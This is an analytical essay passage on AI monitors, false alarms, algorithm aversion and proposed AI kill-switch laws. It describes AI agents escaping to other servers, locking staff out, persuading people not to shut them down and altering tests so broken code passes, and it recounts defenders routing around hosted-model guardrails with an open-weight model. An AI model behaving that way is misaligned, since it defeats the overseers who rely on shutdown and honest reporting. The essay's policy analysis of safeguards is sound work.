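Judging by the airbag that failed to open, many people would prefer the monitor that misses more. Sunstein would not object, because the totals are equal and the preference adds no harm. He would object if that monitor let through $5m of harm and the hospital still preferred it, which would happen only if the hospital's harm weight were above 1.5. With a weight above 4, the hospital would choose no monitor over either of the two that cause harm, even though total harm would then be $10m a year instead of $4m.

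Koehler and Gershoff would ask what else follows from each failure. After a needless stop, nurses may ignore the next warning. After a leak, patients may hide things from their doctors, and nobody can make the records secret again. But Sunstein could include these effects in the total. If the $2m already covers them, a hospital that also applies a harm weight would count them twice. If it doesn't, the three monitors were never equally good. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to include in the total.

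The remaining cost is the distress of patients who suffer because of the hospital's own protection. This distress would have to be worth at least another $1m a year, or half as much as the direct harm from the leaks, to justify choosing a monitor that lets through $5m of harm over the leaky one. That is believable if the leaks expose psychiatric records. It is less believable for the monitor that wrongly stops the system, if staff can usually restart the scheduling software within ten minutes and no patient comes to harm. It could be more believable if a stop interrupted urgent treatment.

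A rule against betrayal would condemn both a monitor that stops the system by mistake and one that leaks data, although the reasons for avoiding a leak are usually better. Sunstein is right that the rule is crude, but some of the harms behind it are real, as Koehler and Gershoff argue. A hospital can give those harms a weight in its decision and count them only once. It can also ask the supplier to change how the monitor can fail. A monitor that runs entirely inside the hospital's own network has fewer ways to leak, and one that pauses a single agent is less likely to interrupt care than one that stops the whole system.

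The hospital relies on its monitor to protect it, but many AI safeguards protect other people from the user. The biologists whom Anthropic's classifiers kept from using Claude Fable 5 had good reason to be annoyed, but betrayal aversion doesn't explain their annoyance, because they had never relied on the classifiers to protect their work. A developer who wanted to reduce that annoyance would do better to cut false alarms than to graph the risk.

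## False alarms and users who abandon a safeguard

When real dangers are rare, even an accurate monitor's alerts will mostly be false alarms. Suppose one AI run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs, it will catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alert in 112 will be real.

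Catching more dangers hardly changes this proportion, but lowering the false-alarm rate changes it a great deal.

| Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts per million runs | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Alerts that are nearly always false can still be worth checking. If each check takes $500 of an engineer's time, checking every alert pays off as long as catching a dangerous run saves more than about $56,000. Pausing a run is harder to justify. If a pause costs $2m and ignoring a real danger costs $100m, as in the earlier example, pausing is worthwhile only if the alert has more than a 2% chance of being real. Staff would therefore be acting sensibly if they checked every alert from the first monitor in the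 table but wanted more evidence before pausing a run.

Designers often accept many false alarms on purpose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses few critical events. This approach works only if people keep responding to the alarms.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

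In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

This is a poor strategy unless people can tell which alarms are real. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will ignore three-quarters of the real ones. If every alarm has the same 25% chance of being real, it makes sense to answer either all of them or none. Engineers who behaved like the students would answer about one in 112 alerts from the monitor described above, and probably at most one of the 90 real ones. No student faced alarms anywhere near that unreliable, so this example only illustrates how badly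 the strategy could work.

Responding slowly to warnings can be reasonable when few of them are real. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which participants earned bonuses and paid penalties for accuracy in a background task and speed in responding to warnings. They responded quickly when most warnings were real and slowly when few were, and their strategies were close to the best possible for those payments. An engineer with other work to do may also be right to leave a doubtful alert for ten minutes.

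It is less clear how much the exact number of false alarms matters. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had experienced a false alarm moved over more slowly for a later emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true warnings, but two false alarms were no worse than one. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable.

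Air traffic controllers seem to cope much better. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning that aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. An engineer woken at night by a monitor has not been watching the AI system, so the controllers' record may be a poor guide to how the engineer will respond.

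False alarms can also burden people who keep responding to them. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports that experts judged 313 conflict alerts, nearly all of those reviewed, to be false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts added to their workload and 10 said the alerts reduced their awareness of the situation.

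### Paying too much for a warning

People may tolerate false alarms too readily when they choose a warning system, and regret it later. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked 207 people how much they would pay for warnings of different quality. Participants lost $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black, unless they had paid $5 for protection before seeing it.

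If the chance of a black ball is 10%, the best choice without a warning is to go unprotected and lose $2 on average. With a perfect warning, a person pays $5 for protection one time in ten, or 50 cents on average, so the warning is worth $1.50. A warning that never misses but also sounds on a third of safe occasions is worth nothing, because someone who follows it pays for protection four times in ten, which again costs $2 on average.

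When the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, participants offered about 61 cents too much for warnings that gave false alarms but never missed. When it was 30% or 50%, they offered about 44 cents too little, though the evidence for this is weaker. Dangerous AI runs are presumably much rarer than black balls in this experiment. If companies also overvalue such warnings when danger is rare, some will adopt a monitor that was never worth having, then drop it when they discover how burdensome its false alarms are. Their mistake would be adopting the monitor, though an outsider might see dropping it as a bias against safeguards.

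False alarms also made people distrust a warning system when it was silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes people's reluctance to act on an alarm, which false alarms cause, from their reluctance to relax when there is no alarm, which misses cause. But when Ugarov and colleagues gave people an all-clear from a warning that sometimes raised false alarms and never missed, 28% paid for protection, compared with 5% when the warning was perfect, even though the all-clear was completely reliable in both cases. Ugarov and colleagues think many people don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A monitor that interrupts harmless work may therefore lose its users' confidence even if it has never missed an attack.

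### Silencing an alarm on an oil rig

People can also keep a detector but disconnect its alarm. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon did this before the oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Its chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, testified that the general alarm was in "inhibited" mode because "they did not want people woken up at 3 a.m. from false alarms", according to Fox News' *rig worker fire alarm system on gulf rig disabled before oil spill*. The alarm did not sound automatically during the emergency, and workers had to use the loudspeakers.

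Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010) quotes its statement that the bridge was monitoring hundreds of working alarms. The rig's chief mechanic also wrote that several gas alarms had gone off in the engine control room. According to gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, an inhibited detector still alerts the bridge but does not set off the general alarm, which is useful where welding smoke or shower steam could cause false alarms.

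Silencing those detectors was reasonable, because a crew that is repeatedly woken by sirens will be tired and may stop believing them. But somebody on the bridge then had to notice a real alarm and sound the general alarm. An AI company that has its monitor message staff instead of pausing runs also gets fewer interruptions but relies on people to respond. Whether this is wise depends on how quickly and reliably the staff act.

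### Abandoning an algorithm that makes mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will drop a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. In three of their five studies, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own but in one study someone else's. Before choosing, participants in four of the studies had seen the model's results, the person's, both or neither, while in the other study everyone had seen both.

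The model forecast better than people in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Among those who had seen both sets of results, 83% had seen the model do better. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

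In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell much less after they saw their own mistakes, and that fall could have been due to chance. Choosing their own forecasts over the model's reduced their average bonus from $1.78 to $1.38.

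Learning that a model is less accurate than hoped is a good reason to trust it less, but not to replace it with something worse. The same applies to monitors. Suppose a supplier states that a company's monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the monitor raises one false alarm in its first 100 harmless runs, the company has learned almost nothing and has no reason to drop it. If it raises five, the company should suspect that the stated rate is wrong, because a monitor with a true rate of 1% would raise five or more only about 0.3% of the time.

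Later research suggests that people don't always react this way. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* reports the opposite pattern in 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. Patients' own mistakes increased their use of an algorithm more than the algorithm's mistakes reduced it. A laboratory experiment suggested that the results differ because people were harder on algorithms in one-off decisions, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, and harder on themselves in repeated ones. Engineers who deal with a monitor every day may therefore be more forgiving than a manager who decides once, after a bad week, whether to cancel it.

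The size of the errors matters too. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared when the AI's reported error was small enough or the human forecaster's was large enough. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, knowing that either economists or chatbots had written them. However, participants in that experiment were judging separate answers rather than deciding whether to keep using a system that had failed them.

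Familiarity may explain some of the aversion. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 applicants who would not graduate. When officers normally did the job, people rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the officer's identical failure at 4.23. When algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. This resembles status quo bias, and it suggests that people will judge a new kind of AI monitor more harshly than they would once most companies had one.

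People may be more reluctant to use a safeguard when the stakes are high, which is when a good one is most valuable. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* found that people avoided algorithms more often when a decision had more serious consequences. Training may not help much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which asked people to identify aircraft, members of the public rejected correct advice from an algorithm 45.1% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a sample from the US Military Academy.

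These experiments all concern advice or forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about safeguards. Someone who drops a forecasting model usually relies on human judgment instead, but a company that drops an AI monitor may have nobody who could read millions of records in its place. That might make the company more reluctant to drop the monitor, or the company might drop it and not notice what it had lost.

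### How this differs from betrayal aversion

Someone who is averse to betrayal may refuse a safeguard after learning that it could harm them, before it has ever malfunctioned. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were fairly willing to use the model until they saw it make mistakes, and those mistakes were ordinary inaccuracies rather than betrayals.

*Till Tech Do Us Part* separates the two reactions more directly. In an experimental financial market, people could delegate decisions to a human adviser or an algorithmic one, with the same risk of betrayal from either. Betrayal aversion made them less willing to use the human adviser, which cut their later earnings by 20%, but it had no such effect with the algorithm. This fits the trust games, in which people minded bad treatment by a person more than bad luck from a machine, but it fits less well with the airbag experiments,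 in which people reacted strongly to a device. Perhaps people feel betrayed by a machine when it injures them but not when it loses them money.

A supplier can get some idea of why customers reject a monitor from when they reject it. If they refuse it after reading about its possible failures, the supplier may need to change how the monitor can fail. If they install it and cancel after a month of interruptions, the supplier should reduce false alarms.

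### When guardrails blocked the defenders

During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's incident responders had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the attacking AI agents had done. They first tried leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which they ran on their own computers. With AI analysis, they did in hours what would usually have taken days.

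They were right to switch, because the guardrails were blocking urgent, legitimate work and the replacement could do the job. The replacement also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. As a commenter on the disclosure pointed out, this is easier for a company with plenty of hardware. Smaller organisations may therefore have to put up with the refusals.

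The guardrails may still have been worth having for everyone else. Borah (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* that a classifier can't tell a person studying an exploit from one building it. Making the classifier better at recognising attack code would therefore not have helped the responders, because the provider needed to know who they were.

However, a guardrail prevents less harm if attackers can also switch to an open-weight model. In this case the attacking models were OpenAI's own, running with their classifiers off for a test, so the refusals hindered the defenders and did nothing to stop the attack. The case is unusual, and many would-be attackers may lack the skill or hardware to run a capable model themselves. But each time open-weight models improve, guardrails on hosted models prevent fewer attacks, while false alarms continue to hinder legitimate users.

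A biologist who stopped using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of its biology block would also have had a good reason. Refusing to try it again after Anthropic eased the block in August would look more like the mistake that Dietvorst and colleagues describe. Someone in drug development would still have had a good reason to stay away, because the model remained unusable for that work.

### Keeping users without weakening the safeguard

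A developer can run a monitor silently before letting it block anything, as Anthropic's researchers did when they tested a classifier on a month of real traffic. A silent trial soon gives a rough false-alarm rate, since a monitor with a 1% rate will raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs. The trial is much less useful for measuring how often the monitor misses dangerous runs. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, a trial of 1,000 runs will probably include none, so the developer also has to test the monitor with simulated attacks.

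While the monitor runs silently, it protects no one unless staff read its alerts. The hypothetical shutdown mechanism described earlier prevents $60m of expected losses a year, so a month of silent running gives up $5m. The trial would pay for itself if it led to changes that avoided three false stops at $2m each. It might also help keep users, since people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies were more willing to rely on a model whose mistakes they had not seen, but those studies didn't test this.

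Graded responses let a monitor act on weak evidence without stopping work. Suppose the monitor that raises 10,089 alerts in a million runs can mark 150 of them as serious, and 60 of those are real. If the company pauses runs only for serious alerts and has staff check the rest, it will pause 90 harmless runs instead of 9,999. But the other 9,939 alerts will include 30 real dangers, which staff may overlook. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* treats alerts that indicate how likely a danger is as a subject for further research, so the case for such alerts is based more on arithmetic like this than on experiments.

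An appeal route gives users some control over a safeguard that has wrongly blocked them. The nearest evidence comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly. Providers can't let everyone adjust a safety classifier, because attackers would adjust it too. A three-day appeal would also have been useless to Hugging Face's responders. Vetting security teams in advance and exempting them from the ordinary guardrails would suit emergencies better.

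Published error rates might make users more or less patient with a safeguard. Antoniou cites an experiment by Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel and Michel Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people rely on it more, although they still used it too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people relied on a model less after watching it perform. Users may accept a summary of errors more easily than a series of mistakes they see themselves, particularly if the summary also gives the error rate of the alternative.

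A monitor can have a 1% false-alarm rate even though 99% of its alerts are false, and a customer who has read only the first figure will feel misled when the alerts start. A developer should publish both figures, along with the share of dangers the monitor catches. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that people trust an algorithm more when they believe it can learn from its errors. A developer could honestly say that its monitor learns from false alarms only if it used them to improve the monitor.

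## Arguments that an AI shutdown switch would do more harm than good

A company could not drop a legally required shutdown switch the way it can drop a monitor that raises too many false alarms. US politicians proposed several laws in 2026 that would require such a switch, and critics replied that it would do more harm than good. If the critics are right, people who resist these switches are making a sound judgement, even if some are also biased.

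### What the proposals would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100m of computing power to develop, and applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500m from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off particular users, and shut the system down.

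The secretary could also order a company to use this ability after any of the following:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or does at least $100m of economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

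Events during structured testing don't count. The secretary could fine a company up to $20m for each day it defied an order. But the company itself would carry out the order, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch but would let companies decide when to use it. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a switch seemed the only idea achievable in the near term. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy refused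 because another study could delay action. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill with a shutdown requirement, in September 2024. On September 18, 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety and to consider a kill switch, The Indian Express (2026) reported. The order was less of a reversal than it may seem, because he had not rejected the idea of being able to shut a model down. His main complaint in 2024 was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security.

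None of these proposals was law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. California published recommendations on November 18 that included a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. On November 19, three members of Congress outlined another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

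The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) says this is because the superintelligent systems would come from the United States. A British switch would do little against a system running in American data centres. This limit is a reason to want an international agreement as well, but it doesn't show that a switch for systems running in Britain would be harmful.

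### The argument step by step

The critics make different points, but together these amount to one argument:

1. Somebody could hijack a switch or abuse it.
2. Suddenly stopping AI that many people use would do serious damage.
3. A switch would not stop the kind of system it is meant for.
4. Requiring a switch would therefore do more harm than good.

In a well-known version of the hijacking objection, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that kill switches built into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run advanced AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, is more worried about misuse by officials. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency.

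In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a model suddenly becoming unavailable could disrupt businesses overnight, because they have built AI into their daily work. Paul asked the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that a switch won't save people from an AI much more intelligent than they are, because the AI could persuade them not to use it. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by lawyers and technologists, comes closest to stating the whole argument. It says a switch would not solve the problem its supporters have in mind and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure.

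A shutdown switch that could never stop a dangerous system would do more harm than good if it caused any harm at all. If it could stop some dangerous systems, these critics would need to compare the losses it prevents with the losses it causes, and none of them gives figures for either.

### Hijacking a switch that already exists

Developers can already stop models that run on their own servers. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", because one can unplug a cable. A criminal who wanted to stop a developer's service could therefore attack its existing controls. The case against a legally required switch depends on how much risk the requirement would add.

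Requiring a shutdown switch might make hijacking somewhat easier. A company that can now stop its models only by having several teams shut down several data centres might build one control panel that stops them in seconds. The panel would be useful in an emergency but would also be a better target. A criminal could also forge a government shutdown order, though the company could check with Homeland Security before obeying.

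Nvidia's objection is much stronger when applied to switches inside chips. The owner of a data centre can already turn it off, but a switch in the chip could let somebody else do so remotely. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has suggested a version in which each chip must receive a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Blocking the message would stop the chip, so an AI system couldn't defeat the switch that way, but anyone else could use the same method to shut the chip down. Even without an attack, if the message service worked 99.99% of the time, it would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and every chip that depended on it would stop. Allowing chips to run for a day without a message would prevent most of these false stops, but it would also give a dangerous system an extra day to run.

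Dividing control among several people can make both theft and paralysis less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a criminal steals a given person's key, and a 10% chance that this person is unreachable in an emergency. With one key holder, there is a 1% chance each year that a thief gets control of the switch and a 10% chance that nobody can use it in an emergency. If there are three holders and any two can act together, those chances fall to about 0.03% and 2.8%. As with monitors that vote, the benefit depends on the thefts and absences being independent, and it would be much smaller if all three holders kept their keys on the same company network.

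Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but may act even if both disagree. Even requiring two of the three to agree would be weak protection against a president who wanted to punish a company, because all three work for the president.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives the court no deadline for a decision. An unjustified shutdown could therefore last for weeks. If each order expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it, the power would still be useful in an emergency but would be much harder to abuse.

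The conditions for an order are also too loose. An AI agent meant to fix a program may instead alter the tests so the broken program passes. Read literally, the definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers this, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended and the definition doesn't require any harm. The order would have to be proportionate, so a court might reject a complete shutdown over a minor incident. Still, an official looking for an excuse to act against a large AI company could probably find an incident that qualified.

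### The government order of June 2026

On June 12, before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest AI models. The order led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, describes this as the first use of export controls against an AI model already in service.

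The government said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around the safeguards and make a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, already known to regulators, and also present in competing models. No independent process existed for deciding who was right. It is also unsettled whether giving online access to a model counts as an "export".

Critics can reasonably cite this episode as evidence that a government will stop an AI system when the facts are in dispute. The order was about foreigners, but American users also lost access, so it stopped far more than its stated target. The episode is weaker evidence of deliberate abuse. Rozenshtein points to the government's open hostility to Anthropic, but officials who sincerely believed that a model could produce cyber weapons might have done the same. The episode is also a poor test of how much damage a sudden stop would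 do, because the models were new and few businesses could have come to depend on them.

The order is poor evidence against the AI Kill Switch Act, because the government issued it under existing law. The Act might not have allowed the order, because a model that someone misuses by tricking it into helping with an attack has not necessarily resisted shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The demonstration may also have counted as structured testing. But the Act would leave export controls as they are, so the government could use them again to avoid the Act's limits. A law intended to prevent a repeat would have to restrict export controls too.

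Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should write proper rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the order that the government should have the power to stop a model, with protections against arbitrary use. Neither treats the possibility of abuse as a reason to have no shutdown power.

### Stopping AI that people depend on

A sudden shutdown would do more damage as more people come to rely on AI. *The Indian Express* notes that power grids and financial systems are so interconnected that an abrupt stop could disrupt daily life. According to Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, small companies are particularly exposed because many depend on the same few models.

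An emergency doesn't always call for a complete shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider several less drastic measures when writing the rules.

| Measure | What users still have | Danger that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | Full service for everyone else | The same behaviour in other accounts |
| Disable one capability, such as running code | Everything else the system can do | Harm that doesn't require that capability |
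| Throttle the system | A slower service | A slower attack |
| Return to an earlier version | A less capable system | Faults that both versions share |
| Shut the system down | Nothing, unless there is a backup | Copies running elsewhere |

Throttling is a good choice when an agent is doing harm gradually, because staff can investigate while hospitals and banks keep a slower service, but a poor one when a single command could do the damage. Reverting to an earlier version works only if the company has kept that version ready and has enough computing power to run it for all users at once.

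The bill has a gap that its supporters could easily close. When writing the general rules, the secretary must consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't expressly require the secretary to consider what the order itself would disrupt, even though that is one of the critics' main worries.

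Paul's objection to an open-ended requirement also depends on how Congress drafts it. The AI Kill Switch Act's $500m revenue threshold would exempt a small company's prescription software, but the Act could still affect the software indirectly if the company had built it on a large developer's model. The company should have a fallback anyway, since an ordinary outage could also stop the model. A fallback would make both outages and deliberate stops less harmful, and ITPro's experts advise businesses to arrange one whether or not a switch becomes compulsory.

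Even with all these precautions, a sudden stop would sometimes hurt people. A mistaken shutdown could delay a patient's treatment, and although the same switch might protect the electricity grid next year, that would not undo the harm to the patient. Any switch carries this risk, and whether it is worth accepting depends partly on how often the switch would work.

### Would it stop a rogue system?

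Vermeer says a local cutoff is easy but calls a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". The difference is whether the people trying to stop a system know where it is and control the computers it runs on. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that anyone trying to shut it down would first have to find all of it.

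A developer's switch should work against an agent that runs on the developer's own servers and isn't resisting. It won't reach a copy that has escaped to somebody else's computers, or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The *Washington Examiner* article opens with a case in between, in which an AI on its developer's servers has locked out the staff by changing the passwords. That would defeat a switch that used the same passwords, but someone could still cut the power. Requiring a separate shutdown method that the AI cannot reach is therefore a sensible answer to this scenario.

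Hinton's objection is harder to answer, because an AI could persuade the person who controls the power not to cut it. An automatic switch avoids this problem but will cause more false stops if it has to act on weak evidence. But Hinton is concerned with systems far more intelligent than people. A switch could still prevent harm from less capable systems, even if it would be useless against those.

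In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the models belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own test, so ending the test would probably have stopped the attack, unless the agents had left programs running on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI had a way to stop them but didn't recognise the danger in time. Vermeer thinks companies often have poor incentives to use a switch even when they have one.

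The AI Kill Switch Act might not have helped when OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test, since it excludes structured testing and OpenAI had not released one of the models. Supporters could reply that the incident stopped being a test once the models broke in, because the bill defines red-teaming, or simulated attack, as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. *Reason* unfairly describes the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to this one incident. The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may also be why it fits the incident so badly.

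### Can a switch be both useless and disastrous?

The claim that a shutdown switch would not work seems to conflict with the claim that it would cause a disaster. If AI is spread over too many data centres for anyone to turn it off, a switch cannot cause a general blackout. *The Indian Express* gives both the spread of data centres, with their backup systems, and the disruption from an abrupt shutdown as reasons against a switch.

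A shutdown switch could be both ineffective and harmful if it stops harmless systems but not dangerous ones. For example, a rogue AI might have copied itself to stolen servers while a hospital's scheduling software still ran on the developer's servers. The developer's switch would then stop the hospital's software and leave the rogue AI running.

However, this defence works only if most dangerous systems would escape. Suppose that a switch stops 90% of dangerous systems on the developer's servers and 5% of those that have escaped. If 80% of dangerous systems stay on the servers, the switch stops 73% of them all. If only 20% stay, it stops 22%. In the earlier invented example, where there is a 1% chance each year of a dangerous system causing $10bn of losses, the switch would prevent $73m of expected losses a year in the first case and $22m in the second. With total costs of $37m a year, it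 would be worth having only in the first case.

Critics might add that an escaped AI would do far more than $10bn of damage. The switch would then prevent a smaller share of all losses, but it would still save just as much by stopping the ordinary systems. In the first case those savings are $72m a year, which would justify the switch even if it never stopped an escaped AI.

Thierer's worry about a "false baseline of safety" is more serious, because such a baseline could make a switch's failures cause additional harm. If companies met the legal requirement and then stopped working on better protection, the switch could leave people less safe even if it never misfired. Any minimum standard could have this effect, depending on how much companies would otherwise have done, which Thierer doesn't estimate. He thinks they would compete on safety. That is believable when a developer's business customers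 inspect its controls, but less so when the dangers fall mainly on the public.

### An emergency button and a stock market brake

Shutdown safeguards have caused disasters before. Early on April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed AZ-5, a button meant to shut down the reactor by driving its control rods into the core. The rods absorb neutrons, which slows the reaction, but they also had graphite sections at their lower ends, and the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods during a test.

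As the rods went back in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing parts of the rods could slow it. Power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency judged in its 1992 report, INSAG-7, that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor in the accident, though the group was less certain about what began the surge.

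The chance that a shutdown switch will cause harm can depend on when it is used. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown button was most dangerous when the reactor was in an unusual and unstable state, which was also when operators were most likely to need it. Similarly, an AI shutdown that works well in a calm test might be much more harmful when thousands of agents are halfway through bank transfers, or when everyone moves to a backup at the same time. This is an inference from a reactor, but developers can check it by practising shutdowns under heavy load. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't expressly require such practice, and many companies that use AI agents haven't tried it. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

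Engineers had seen the problem with the control rods at another Soviet reactor in 1983, but the Chernobyl operators did not understand the danger. After the accident, engineers kept the emergency shutdown but changed the rods, made them enter the core faster, and required operators to keep more of them inserted.

Under rules that took effect on January 4, 2016, China's stock market would halt trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies fell 5%, and close for the day if it fell 7%. The market fell far enough to close early that same day. On January 7 it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening.

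The halt was supposed to give investors time to calm down. But once prices had fallen by 5%, investors knew that another small drop would stop them selling until the next day, so many hurried to sell first. Economists call this a magnet effect. The regulator accepted that it had occurred but did not think the rules were the main cause of the fall. Investors had other reasons to be nervous, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

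The United States has rules similar to China's, but with more widely spaced thresholds. Trading pauses after a 7% fall, pauses again at 13%, and stops for the day at 20%. In March 2020, prices reached the 7% threshold on four days but never reached 13%. This suggests that China's trouble came from the design of its rules and not from the idea of a pause, though it isn't proof, because the two markets differ in many other ways.

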